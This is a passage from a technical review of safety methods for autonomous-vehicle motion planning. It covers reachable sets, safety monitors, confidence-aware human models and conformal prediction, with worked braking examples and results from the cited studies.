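Traffic rules can justify excluding actions without relying on estimated probabilities. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (Althoff and Magdici) argues that probabilistic forecasts can estimate the risk of a maneuver but cannot prove that it is collision-free. A set-based prediction can prove this if its assumptions hold. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends such predictions to road users who may be hidden from view, for example behind a parked truck.

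Traffic rules have to apply to whole paths. Suppose a car is behind a slow truck where a sign forbids passing. Removing the oncoming lane from the car's reachable set still leaves the free space ahead of the truck, which the car can reach only by passing illegally. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a no-passing sign to compare simply removing forbidden regions with computing the set of all legal behaviors.

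Predicting positions only at separate time steps can also leave gaps, since a car may cross the vehicle's path between two steps. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) closes these gaps with a rectangle that covers the reachable sets of two consecutive steps. Its guarantee depends on the explicit assumption that the other vehicles obey certain traffic rules.

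Drivers do break them, as at the stop sign in the nuScenes scene. When CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, detects a violation, it immediately drops the corresponding assumption for that road user only, and their predicted set grows. The sets for other road users stay smaller, so the vehicle does not have to stop everywhere because of one violation.

After an illegal cut-in, an autonomous vehicle may be unable to keep the required distance at every moment, and a planner that treats this distance as a hard constraint would then find no path. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) instead gives violations a high penalty, so that the planner can still choose the least bad path.

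Like lowering β after a surprising action, dropping an assumption after a violation can correct the prediction too late. Under the assumption that a driver will stop at a line, the predicted set grows only after the driver has crossed it. The car in the nuScenes scenes would then be unable to stop before the intersection if it was already within 22 m of it.

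## Combining the human model with a worst-case safety monitor

A prediction that widens only after a driver has done something unexpected can widen too late to prevent a collision. Many designs therefore add a safety monitor, which takes over from the planner only when the vehicle is about to lose its last way to avoid a collision. The monitor works backwards from a collision to find the situations in which the vehicle could no longer avoid it.

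### The backward reachable tube

Those situations make up the backward reachable tube. It contains every joint state of the vehicle and the road user from which the vehicle cannot avoid a collision within a given time if the road user takes the worst allowed actions. The calculation is a game, much like the chase that FaSTrack solves for a vehicle and its planned path. Here the road user tries to cause a collision and the vehicle tries to prevent it:

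V(x) = max over the vehicle's controls, min over the road user's actions, of the smallest distance reached over time,

where x is the joint state and a negative distance means that the two overlap. The tube consists of all states with V(x) ≤ 0. Computing V can take days, but designers do it in advance and store the result as a table.

Suppose an automated vehicle at 20 m/s is catching up with a car at 15 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes fully, it stops after about 14.1 m, while the automated vehicle needs 25 m. At these speeds, the tube therefore contains every gap below 10.9 m.

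Avoiding the car's forward reachable set is stricter, because that set ignores how the vehicle might respond. If the vehicle plans to hold 20 m/s for two seconds, it would cover 40 m, and by then the car might have stopped after 14 m. To keep this plan outside the forward set, the vehicle needs a gap of 26 m. The backward tube allows a gap of 10.9 m because the vehicle can abandon its plan and brake as soon as the car does.

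Outside the tube, the planner can choose any control. At its edge, the monitor replaces the planner's choice with the control that raises V fastest against the road user's worst action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of switching the least restrictive in principle, but warns that the controls can switch rapidly back and forth (chatter) if the planner keeps steering toward the edge.

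### What a full-size car revealed

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested a gentler monitor on X1, a full-size experimental car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as when one car is joining a highway and the other is leaving it. The planner proposed a new path about three times a second, and a controller steered X1 along it, updating 100 times a second.

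Near the edge of the tube, several controls are often safe, and the best avoidance maneuver is only the most extreme of them. When V fell to 0.05 or less, the controller therefore allowed every control u that would keep V from falling, whatever the other driver did:

min over the other driver's actions of ∇V · f(x, u, action) ≥ 0,

where f is the rate at which the joint state changes. Among these controls, it chose the one that best followed the planned path.

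For safety, the other car was virtual. A person drove it with a joystick and sometimes swerved blindly toward X1. The average speed was about 8 m/s. A controller that only followed the planned path did not react to the swerves, and one that switched to the best avoidance maneuver made X1 swerve far out of its lane. The new controller was almost as safe as the switching one, and passengers would have felt forces almost as mild as those from path-following alone. In a separate simulation, a car whose controller predicted that the other car would keep its speed and heading collided with it.

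Yet V dropped below zero with all of the controllers, once from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. V is a distance in meters, so −0.3 means the cars would overlap by 30 cm if both drivers played the game perfectly. Leung and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the steering. They calculated V as if X1 could turn its wheels instantly, but the wheels take about two seconds to move from one limit to the other. In the braking example, a half-second delay before the brakes take hold would move the edge of the tube from 10.9 m to 20.9 m. The table was also coarse, with neighboring entries 2.5 m apart along the road, even though it had ten million entries and took 70 hours to compute.

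A larger safety margin would not have solved the problem. V was only about 0.5 when the cars drove normally side by side, so a margin above that would have made the lane swap impossible. Even with a margin of 0.05, the other car could make X1 swerve by driving slightly off-center in its own lane. The tube thus overestimated what X1 could do and guarded against movements that the other driver was unlikely to make. A better vehicle model can correct the overestimate, but ruling out unlikely movements requires a human model.

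### A smaller tube for a predictable driver

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) keeps the collision game but allows the road user fewer actions. It chooses these actions with a second game, which describes how people drive, with one driver leading and the other following. The leader picks a path assuming the other driver will make room, and the follower adapts to that path. In either role, the person is Boltzmann-rational, but chooses among whole paths by their total reward over the next two seconds. A follower's reward depends on what the vehicle plans to do, so braking to let the vehicle in can be the follower's best choice.

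The monitor starts each round with a joint probability distribution over the person's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It updates the probabilities of these six combinations using both cars' recent movements, and then averages the six forecasts of the person's next path. It drops every candidate path with a probability of 0.001 or less and finds the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining paths. The person in the collision game may use any control within these bounds at any time. Finally, the monitor looks up the tube for these bounds in a collection computed in advance.

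In the braking example, suppose none of the remaining paths contains braking harder than 2 m/s². If the vehicle brakes fully, it matches the car's speed after 0.8 seconds and closes the gap by 2.1 m. The edge of the tube therefore moves from 10.9 m to 2.1 m.

When the person stops behaving like a leader or a follower, the belief shifts to β = 0.1, more of the candidate paths pass the threshold, and the tube grows back toward the full one. How soon this happens depends on the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a nearly uniform forecast gives each a probability of about 0.01, so they all pass once the belief in β = 0.1 exceeds roughly 10%. With 500 candidates, the belief has to exceed 50%. With 2,000, each path would have a probability of 0.0005 even at full belief, so the rule would drop them all. Designers therefore must choose the threshold and the number of candidates together,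 and the candidates must include the most extreme maneuvers.

Related methods select the tube differently. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) infers how willing a driver is to negotiate and combines tubes for different acceleration limits until they cover a chosen share of the probability. A share of 100% gives the full tube. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) makes β an input to the stored function, so the set can change smoothly with confidence instead of jumping between stored versions.

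### Simulated drivers and recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of driver. One followed the leader-follower model, one followed it with noise, and one held the controls constant, as a distracted driver might. Each number in the table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner across 20 interactions.

| Driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
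|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Unmodeled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The paper defines these figures as numbers of time steps but discusses them as percentages. Either way, the adaptive tube greatly reduced overrides for drivers who fit the model and hardly changed them for the unmodeled driver. With drivers who followed the model exactly, the vehicle's reward rose by 28% at the roundabout and 24% on the highway. No run ended in a collision, but 20 collision-free runs are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

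Two more tests at the roundabout show why the method needs both β and the leader-follower model. In one, Tian and colleagues removed β, so the monitor always relied fully on the leader-follower model. With the unmodeled driver, the collision rate was 25, which must be a percentage because there were only 20 interactions, and corresponds to five collisions. In the other test, they kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the vehicle. Drivers who made room for the vehicle then looked unpredictable, which kept confidence low. The monitor overrode the planner at a rate of 24.7, about as often as with the full tube.

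They also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the automated vehicle. The adaptive tube flagged significantly fewer of these interactions as unsafe than the full tube did. On average, it was still larger than a tube computed in hindsight from the controls the other driver used over the next two seconds. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the adaptive tube still protects the vehicle. But the comparison uses average areas, so the adaptive tube could still have been too small at some moments or have missed the area that mattered for safety.

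### When confidence falls too late

A more serious gap in the method is that the vehicle may already be inside the full tube when confidence falls and the tube grows.

In the braking example, a vehicle 6 m behind the car is outside the small tube, which ends at 2.1 m, but well inside the full one, which ends at 10.9 m. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the vehicle hits it 1.2 seconds later at a relative speed of 5 m/s, even if the monitor reacts instantly. If the monitor takes half a second to lose confidence in the human model, the relative speed at impact is 9 m/s. Half a second is optimistic, since detection took at least 0.9 seconds in the pedestrian example of Bajcsy and colleagues.

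The simulations by Tian and colleagues probably did not test this case. Their unmodeled driver behaved the same way throughout, so confidence in the human model had time to fall before the cars were close. A harder test would use a driver who cooperates until the gap is small and then brakes or speeds up.

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the assumption in earlier safety methods that the vehicle's knowledge will not change over the period being calculated. They list the method of Tian and colleagues among those without recursive safety, the guarantee that a vehicle with a safe option now will also have one at the next step. Always staying outside the full tube would restore this guarantee, but it would lose all the benefit of using the human model.

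### Planning with the monitor in mind

Changing the planner can also reduce overrides while keeping the full tube. An ordinary planner may start to overtake because the other driver will probably stay in lane, without accounting for the emergency maneuver that a small drift would trigger. Suppose overtaking now improves the planner's objective by 4 units but carries a 10% chance of an override, which worsens it by 60. The expected loss from the override is 6 units, so the vehicle should wait.

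*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that makes this comparison. The planner builds a tree with up to 70 nodes, each a possible future moment. Along each branch, it assumes certain actions by the other driver, updates its belief about that driver's intent and β, and checks whether the monitor would step in. It then looks for the plan with the lowest average cost, including the cost of likely overrides. Solving this problem takes about 60 milliseconds.

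The tests used 50 recorded human trajectories for highway overtaking and 50 for an intersection. On average, SHARP performed at least 16% better than a planner with the same predictions and monitor that did not anticipate overrides. The recorded drivers could not react to the vehicle, but SHARP also did better in 50 runs with a simulated driver who did react. SHARP handles only one other driver in real time and assumes perfect sensing.

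SHARP avoids the late-reversion problem because its monitor always guards against every allowed human action. But if the full tube leaves no room to merge, anticipating the monitor's overrides only helps the planner wait more smoothly.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the worst-case game in both layers. Its planner penalizes candidate paths that enter the tube, and a filter then makes the smallest change to the chosen control that keeps V from falling too fast. In simulated U-turns across traffic, this was safer and more efficient than several other kinds of planner. The filter applies a separate constraint for each nearby vehicle, and if no control satisfies all of them, it allows violations but penalizes them heavily. That is sensible in an emergency, when the vehicle has to do something, but it means the filter cannot guarantee safety in dense traffic.

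### Including the belief in the game

*Deception Game* keeps the smaller tube but no longer treats the belief as fixed. The state of the game includes the belief b, so the calculation covers how each action would change what the vehicle knows. The planner considers several types of road user, such as a pedestrian and a Segway rider, each with a known set of possible actions. At every step, the road user may take any action that belongs to a type with enough probability:

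U(x, b) = all actions in U_θ(x) for every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε.

This set excludes a type's actions while the type is unlikely and includes them again if its probability recovers. The game accounts for this possibility in advance.

Suppose the car in the braking example has either a gentle driver, who brakes at up to 2 m/s², or a hard-braking one, who brakes at up to 8 m/s². The threshold ε is 20% and the belief in the hard-braking driver is 15%. A monitor that treats this belief as fixed allows a gap of 2.1 m. In the new game, braking at 2 m/s² counts as evidence about the driver. If the hard-braking driver is twice as likely to brake this way, one observation raises the belief to 26%, which is above the threshold, so braking at 8 m/s² becomes possible. If an observation takes half a second, the vehicle has that long to slow down before the hard braking can start, and it needs a gap of 5.5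 m. This is safer than 2.1 m but only about half of what the full tube requires.

The guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis, which assumes that people never take an action unless the vehicle has already assigned a probability of at least ε to some type that matches the action. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² without any earlier sign violates this assumption.

This game gives the worst-case road user an incentive to deceive and the vehicle an incentive to gather information. In one simulation, a person crossing the road alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider. The vehicle turned left, which prompted a movement that revealed the person was a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the right.

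Hu and colleagues tested a simplified version of this crossing with an exact solution of the game and 1,000 trials per policy, counting a collision or leaving the road as a failure. They compared the new policy with a contingency policy, which ignores unlikely types and does not plan for their return. When people satisfied the inference hypothesis, the contingency policy failed in 3.1% of trials and the new policy in none. This difference is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much late reversion increases failures. The new policy took 4.7 seconds on average to get past, compared with 6.3 seconds for a policy that guarded against all types at all times. When people could act like types with a probability as low as 5%, the new policy failed in 3.3% of trials and the fully guarded policy still in none.

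A larger version added nine possible destinations for the person. The game then had 18 variables, too many to solve exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the solution. The table gives the share of trials that failed and, in parentheses, the share that either failed or did not finish within 10 seconds.

| Simulated person | Ignores unlikely types | Guards against all types | Belief in the state |
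|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, obeys the inference hypothesis | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceptive, free to violate it | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Seeks a collision, ignores the belief | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Walks to a goal with some noise | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The new policy did best with everyone except the person who could violate the inference hypothesis. With that person, it failed more than four times as often as the policy that guarded against all types. That policy also failed often, though it should not fail from a safe starting position, so the neural approximation probably contributes to every failure rate.

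*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), which also proposes a statistical test for such filters, reports that the belief-based filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and completed 99.8% of them. A filter without the belief was safe in 77.7% and completed 37.6%. These results appear to come from the same trials as the first row of the table, with only time-outs counted as incomplete, so they are not independent evidence.

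In the paper's new simulations, failures were far more common when the person took an action outside the inferred set. The person did so in 475 of 20,000 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Hu names delayed inference and badly chosen thresholds or action sets as likely causes of these inference errors.

The method also works with a neural predictor in place of a short list of types, although Hu and colleagues tested this at only one intersection. There, the simulated driver learned to skew the vehicle's predictions with small movements. A planner that trusted the latest prediction and replanned at every step collided. With a recorded driver who was not trying to cause a collision, that planner got through the intersection, as did the belief-based policy and a policy that guarded against every action.

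### Contingency plans and learned action sets

A vehicle can also prepare for unexpected behavior by planning a backup path. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) optimize a nominal path for good progress and comfort together with a contingency path that stays outside the other cars' forward reachable sets. The planner may choose only nominal paths that keep a contingency path available. The vehicle can therefore drive efficiently without needing a single path that suits every possible behavior of the other drivers.

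The planner computes the forward sets from actions it has observed. For each car, it keeps an ellipse around the accelerations seen so far, both along and across the road. It changes the ellipse only when a new acceleration falls outside, replacing it with the smallest ellipse that contains both the old one and the new observation. Updating only then saves computation and prevents small changes in the set from making the ride jerky.

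In simulations and hardware experiments, the method improved efficiency and comfort while maintaining safety. But its efficiency is hard to reconcile with its safety guarantee. If a driver has only braked gently, the first hard braking is also the first observation outside the ellipse, so the set grows after the dangerous action has begun. Yang and colleagues note that the method is compatible with worst-case analysis only if the initial data include the driver's worst-case actions. Because the ellipse never shrinks, a set that starts with all of these actions will always contain them. The designer therefore has to choose between a full set from the beginning and a smaller one that may not contain the first unexpected action. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues use only the last five actions, so their set can shrink, but a hard braking also soon drops out of the data.

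A contingency path still reduces the harm when the other car brakes harder than the planner assumed it could, because a planner that always keeps a way out will usually leave more room than one that relies on a single forecast.

### Frozen vehicles and conditional guarantees

Critics argue that worst-case sets freeze the vehicle, a problem that the 18-variable test exaggerates. In three of the test's four rows, more than 80% of trials failed or went unfinished under the policy that guarded against all types. In the simpler version, which has an exact solution, the same kind of policy was only about 1.5 seconds slower than the belief-based one. Several of the simulated people were also trying to cause a collision, and stopping is a reasonable response to someone who moves into the middle of the road to block a car.

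The recorded traffic is better evidence for the critics. Tian and colleagues found that real drivers were less cautious than even the tube computed in hindsight would require, although that tube limited the other driver to the range of controls they went on to use. One reason is that the game lets the other driver combine these controls in the most harmful way. A monitor based on the full tube would therefore intervene in many situations that people handle without trouble.

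The opposite objection is that a tube without the unlikely actions no longer guarantees anything. This is strictly correct, and the 36.4% failure rate shows how badly such a monitor can do when its assumption is wrong. The full tube's guarantee also depends on an assumption, since X1 left its safe region when the steering was slower than the model assumed. But engineers can measure a car's steering on a test track and correct the model, while no measurement can establish what every driver will do. Designers who use a smaller tube should therefore present it as a way to reduce risk, and report how often drivers in recorded traffic take actions that it excludes.

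They also need to decide what the monitor should do when the vehicle is already inside the full tube. Leung and colleagues doubt that absolute safety is realistic on a crowded road, and suggest replacing the distance in V with a measure of how severe a collision would be. If a collision became unavoidable, the controller would choose a slow or glancing one. When confidence in the human model drops late, reducing the severity of the collision may be the only protection left.

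## Calibrating and testing the complete system

Estimates of β, restricted action sets and smaller collision tubes all depend on a human model and on thresholds that a designer chooses. Conformal prediction instead sets a safety margin from measured forecast errors, without assuming the model is right. The forecasts can come from a Boltzmann model, a neural network or an extrapolation of the current speed.

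### A margin from 19 errors

Suppose a planner forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers have measured the error of 19 such forecasts, each from a different encounter. They want a circle around the next forecast that contains the pedestrian 90% of the time. They sort the errors and use the k-th smallest as the radius, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of errors, α is the accepted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 m, the circle has a radius of 1.4 m.

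If the next encounter is comparable with the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error. Formally, the 20 encounters must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The argument does not depend on the human model, so a bad model still gives a valid circle, but the circle will be large.

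Stricter targets need more data. A 90% target requires at least nine errors and a 99% target at least 99, because otherwise k exceeds n and no finite circle qualifies. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of errors that the engineers might have collected. About one in 20 sets of 19 errors contains, by chance, so few difficult encounters that the true coverage is below 77%. With sets of 1,000 errors, about one in 20 gives coverage below 88%.

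*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the risk of a whole path by adding up the miss rates accepted at each moment, as a planner can with collision probabilities. With ten moments at 10% each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A total of 5% over 20 moments allows only 0.25% at each, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 399 recorded prediction errors. Designers can avoid the sum by recording only the largest error along each path and calibrating on those maximum errors.

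### Widening after a miss

Traffic changes during a drive, so the old errors may stop being comparable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the working miss rate a after every forecast:

a_new = a + s(α − m),

where α is the target, s is the step size, and m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 10% and s = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. With the same 19 errors, one miss takes the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, and the radius becomes the largest recorded error. A second miss takes it to 0.01. The formula then asks for the 20th smallest of 19 errors, so the region becomes unlimited.

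Whatever the road users do, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most (0.9 + s)/(sT), which is 19/T for s = 0.05. After 100 forecasts, the bound still allows a miss rate of up to 29%. It shrinks to one percentage point after 1,900 forecasts, or about 16 minutes at two forecasts a second. Gibbs and Candès used s = 0.005 in their tests on stock-market volatility, and at that step size the bound takes 18,100 forecasts to shrink to one percentage point. A larger step makes the region react faster but also makes it swing between very small and very large.

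Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, built this rule into a planner and tested it on a drone avoiding a frisbee. Like the CUSUM detector, the planner can measure the error of a three-second forecast only after three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m. Their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead, although the planner also relies on forecasts further ahead. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, uses a different update that also responds to accumulated misses, and its bound is also a long-run one.

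Liang and colleagues combine fixed and adaptive margins. Their planner collects a batch of new errors and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the calibration errors. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the planner switches to adaptive margins.

### Why coverage is not safety

The fixed version of conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over comparable cases. The adaptive version guarantees it only over a long run, a guarantee that *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker. Neither version guarantees coverage for the particular pedestrian in front of the vehicle.

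Good average coverage, like a driver model's average error rate, can hide poor performance in one type of scene, such as left turns. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* when they predicted how far a vehicle with damaged actuators would stray from its path. They calibrated separately for different groups of cases. Calibrating separately for left turns would help, but each group needs enough prediction errors of its own, and a group's average can still hide difficult cases.

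The adaptive version has a less obvious weakness on quiet roads, where the working miss rate keeps rising as long as every forecast is a hit. After 100 hits in a row, it has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, and the radius has shrunk from the 18th smallest of the 19 errors to the eighth smallest. The region is therefore smallest after a long uneventful stretch, even though a child might still run into the road. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum radius, though this makes the system more cautious than the target requires.

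### How the vehicle changes the people around it

Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a car that always leaves them plenty of room. The forecast errors are small, so the calibrated margin is small too, and the car starts to pass more closely. Some pedestrians now hurry or step back, which they did not do in the recordings. New recordings would give a different margin, which would change the car's driving again.

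Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for this by changing the margin in rounds. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest errors would justify. The constant κ limits how far people's paths can shift for each meter of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the new radius is

r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

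In a quadcopter simulation, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The radius therefore fell to 3.82 m in the first round instead of going straight to 1.31 m.

They also simulated a car and a pedestrian, deliberately leaving the pedestrian's reaction to the car out of the predictor. With the correction, the radius settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and almost no pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region for the whole path. Recalibrating every round without the correction also brought coverage close to zero at first, but it later recovered. The simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car, so leaving the predicted region did not necessarily mean a collision.

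The correction brings back an assumption about people, because the designer has to know or estimate how strongly they react. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below 1/3. The radius settled in the quadcopter test, but that test used κ = 0.6, so the proof does not apply to it.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) compared one-time calibration with a method that retrains the predictor and recalibrates over four rounds. All the simulated vehicles reacted to each other, and success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

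| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Forecast misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 43% | – | 57% |
| Two | Once | 0% | 0.3% (target 15%) | 90.5% |
| Two | In rounds | 1.5% | 4.1% (target 15%) | 97% |
| Three | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three | Once | 2.3% | 40.4% (target 10%) | 88.5% |
| Three | In rounds | 0% | 7.1% (target 10%) | 97% |

One-time calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. A designer could not have known in advance which error to expect. With two vehicles, the difference in collisions was only three in 200 runs, which may be due to chance. A version without retraining also seemed to settle after four rounds, but its regions began to change again when the researchers continued.

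*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalibrates for the robot's proposed plan, then replans with the new margins. This addresses the cause directly, but the tests were simulations, so the results depend on how realistically the simulated people react.

### Tests on recorded traffic and in crowds

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate the vehicle's distance from others rather than the forecast. For each recorded drive, they measure how much the planner overestimated the smallest gap along its chosen path. They then subtract a calibrated amount from later estimates and certify a path if the result is not negative.

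The experiment used 150 nuPlan drives for calibration and 150 for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. When the planner estimated the gap from a single forecast, the deduction was 1.43 m and 68.7% of the paths received a certificate. When it averaged the worst 10% of its sampled futures, the deduction fell to 0.03 m and 87.3% of the paths received one. The actual gap was at least as large as the calibrated estimate in 93.3% of the test drives with the first method and 96.7% with the second. The better risk estimate therefore made the vehicle less cautious without reducing coverage.

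Under the guarantee, at most 10% of all drives contain a certified path that turns out to be unsafe. This does not mean that 90% of certified paths are safe, because if only 20% of drives received certificates, half of those drives could have a false one and the guarantee would still hold. In the test, there were at most three false certificates in 150 drives.

The deduction for a single forecast also varied by city, from 0.15 m in Pittsburgh to 2.70 m in Singapore. Chang and Ahmed attribute the Singapore value to a few large errors among the 50 calibration drives there, but a vehicle moved to Singapore with Pittsburgh's deduction would still be poorly protected. The other road users in the recordings also could not react to the chosen path. When the researchers let a simpler, uncalibrated version of the check influence a simulated vehicle, it changed 6.8% of the decisions. The collision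 score did not change, and the average smallest gap rose only from 1.22 to 1.24 m. The researchers claim no guarantee for that version.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circle with an ellipse because forecasts often err more in one direction than in others. If errors reach 1 m in one direction but only 0.25 m in the other, an ellipse needs a quarter of the circle's area. In the paper's simulations, a robot moved among 20 pedestrians in a 12 by 12 m area. The ellipses covered 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more of the actual positions than adaptive circles did, while taking up 60% less area.

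When pedestrians moved differently than in training, the robot's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with earlier methods, and its success rate was 5.7 to 7.4 points higher. Part of this improvement may come from the training, which penalized rare, very dangerous episodes more heavily. Li and colleagues cap the region's radius at 1 m to keep it from growing without limit. This undermines the long-run guarantee, which depends on the region being able to grow until the misses stop.

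### Conformal margins compared with β

| | Estimate of β | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Goals, rewards and a list of β values | Errors from comparable encounters | A steady stream of new errors |
| When it reacts | After one observed action | Only after recalibration | Once the forecast time has passed |
| Guaranteed coverage | None | Average over comparable cases | Average over a long run |
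| Identifies the cause | Only if the true goal is on the list | No | No |

At the crossroads, a single observation of the car going straight reduced the probability of β = 5 to almost zero. An adaptive margin for a three-second forecast would have reacted three seconds later. β is therefore the better choice when a driver suddenly departs from the model.

Conformal margins work better than a low-β forecast for a pedestrian who walks steadily toward an unmodeled goal. The low-β forecast underestimates how far the pedestrian will get, but conformal margins are based on measured errors, which include the full distance covered, so they can grow to match.

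Designers can combine calibration with the confidence estimate β by dividing each calibration error by the forecast's spread, then ranking the ratios. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.8, a forecast with a spread of 0.5 m gets a margin of 0.9 m. If β falls and the spread grows to 1.5 m, the margin immediately becomes 2.7 m. The average guarantee still holds for comparable encounters, and β determines which forecasts get the extra margin.

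### Verifying a filter that relies on inference

Conformal methods can also test a finished safety monitor. In June 2026, Hu applied them to the belief-space filter, which guards only against the types of road user that the vehicle still considers likely. This filter can fail because the vehicle has wrongly ruled out an action or because the filter's neural network is inaccurate. A standard test counts both kinds of failure together, so the designer can pass a stricter test only by requiring a larger safety value V everywhere. This makes the vehicle more cautious even where its inference is reliable.

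Hu instead trains a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference will stay correct for the next ten seconds. If the classifier rejects a start, a more conservative filter or a human driver takes over. The test simulates N accepted starts and counts the failures k. With confidence 1 − c, the true failure rate is at most ε if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ c, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

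The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true rate were ε.

In Hu's simulations with a person trained to cause failures, 438 of 20,000 encounters failed without the classifier when the required value of V was 0.1. With c set to 0.00001, the certified safety rate was 97.34%. Raising the required value of V to 0.7 increased the certified rate to 98.7%. With the classifier and the required value at 0.1, 107 of 20,000 accepted encounters failed, giving a certified rate of 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 4.7% of starts.

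The classifier separated the two kinds of failure less cleanly than intended. It cut the failures that involved wrong inference from 338 to 101, and the others from 100 to 6. It removed a larger share of the failures it was not trained to predict, perhaps because it detects difficult starts in general.

The 99.21% also excludes the rejected starts. If the fallback failed in 22% of them, as the filter without a belief did in Hu's other trials, the overall failure rate would be about 1.6%, compared with 2.2% without the classifier. That would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one than when only the accepted starts are counted.

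The guarantee holds for the simulated person with that fixed behavior, provided the filter does not change how people act. Hu expects that less aggressive people will cause fewer failures, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

### A test procedure

A builder should freeze the software, thresholds and calibration data before the test starts. All moments from one drive belong in the same data split, because neighboring moments are too similar to count as separate evidence.

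Some of the simulated road users should follow the human model exactly, to measure how much the safety methods reduce performance when the model is correct. Others should follow it with noise. A third group should behave in ways the model doesn't cover, to test whether confidence in the model falls in time. This group should include a pedestrian who walks steadily toward a goal that is not on the model's list, and a driver who cooperates until the gap is small and then brakes.

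The builder should test the system with both replayed and reactive road users. Replays make comparisons fair, but a replayed driver will not brake for a vehicle that cuts in. Reactive simulated drivers will, but only as programmed. If two planners change order between these tests, as BIBeR and SPDM did when the simulated traffic changed, the ranking depends on the assumed reactions and the builder should not rely on it.

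Next, the builder removes one component at a time and reruns the same scenes. Useful variants have a fixed β, no alarm for unexplained behavior, no conformal margin or no safety monitor. When Tian and colleagues removed β, the unmodeled driver caused collisions that had not occurred with β in place. One component can hide the loss of another. If removing the β estimate leaves the collision rate unchanged but doubles the overrides, the monitor is compensating for worse forecasts.

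Every variant needs the same five measurements:

- **Collision rate**, per encounter and with the impact speed. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also counts violations of the safety constraint that do not end in a collision, which are more frequent and so reveal differences sooner.
- **Override rate**, as the share of time steps in which the monitor changes the planner's control and the share of encounters in which it does so at least once.
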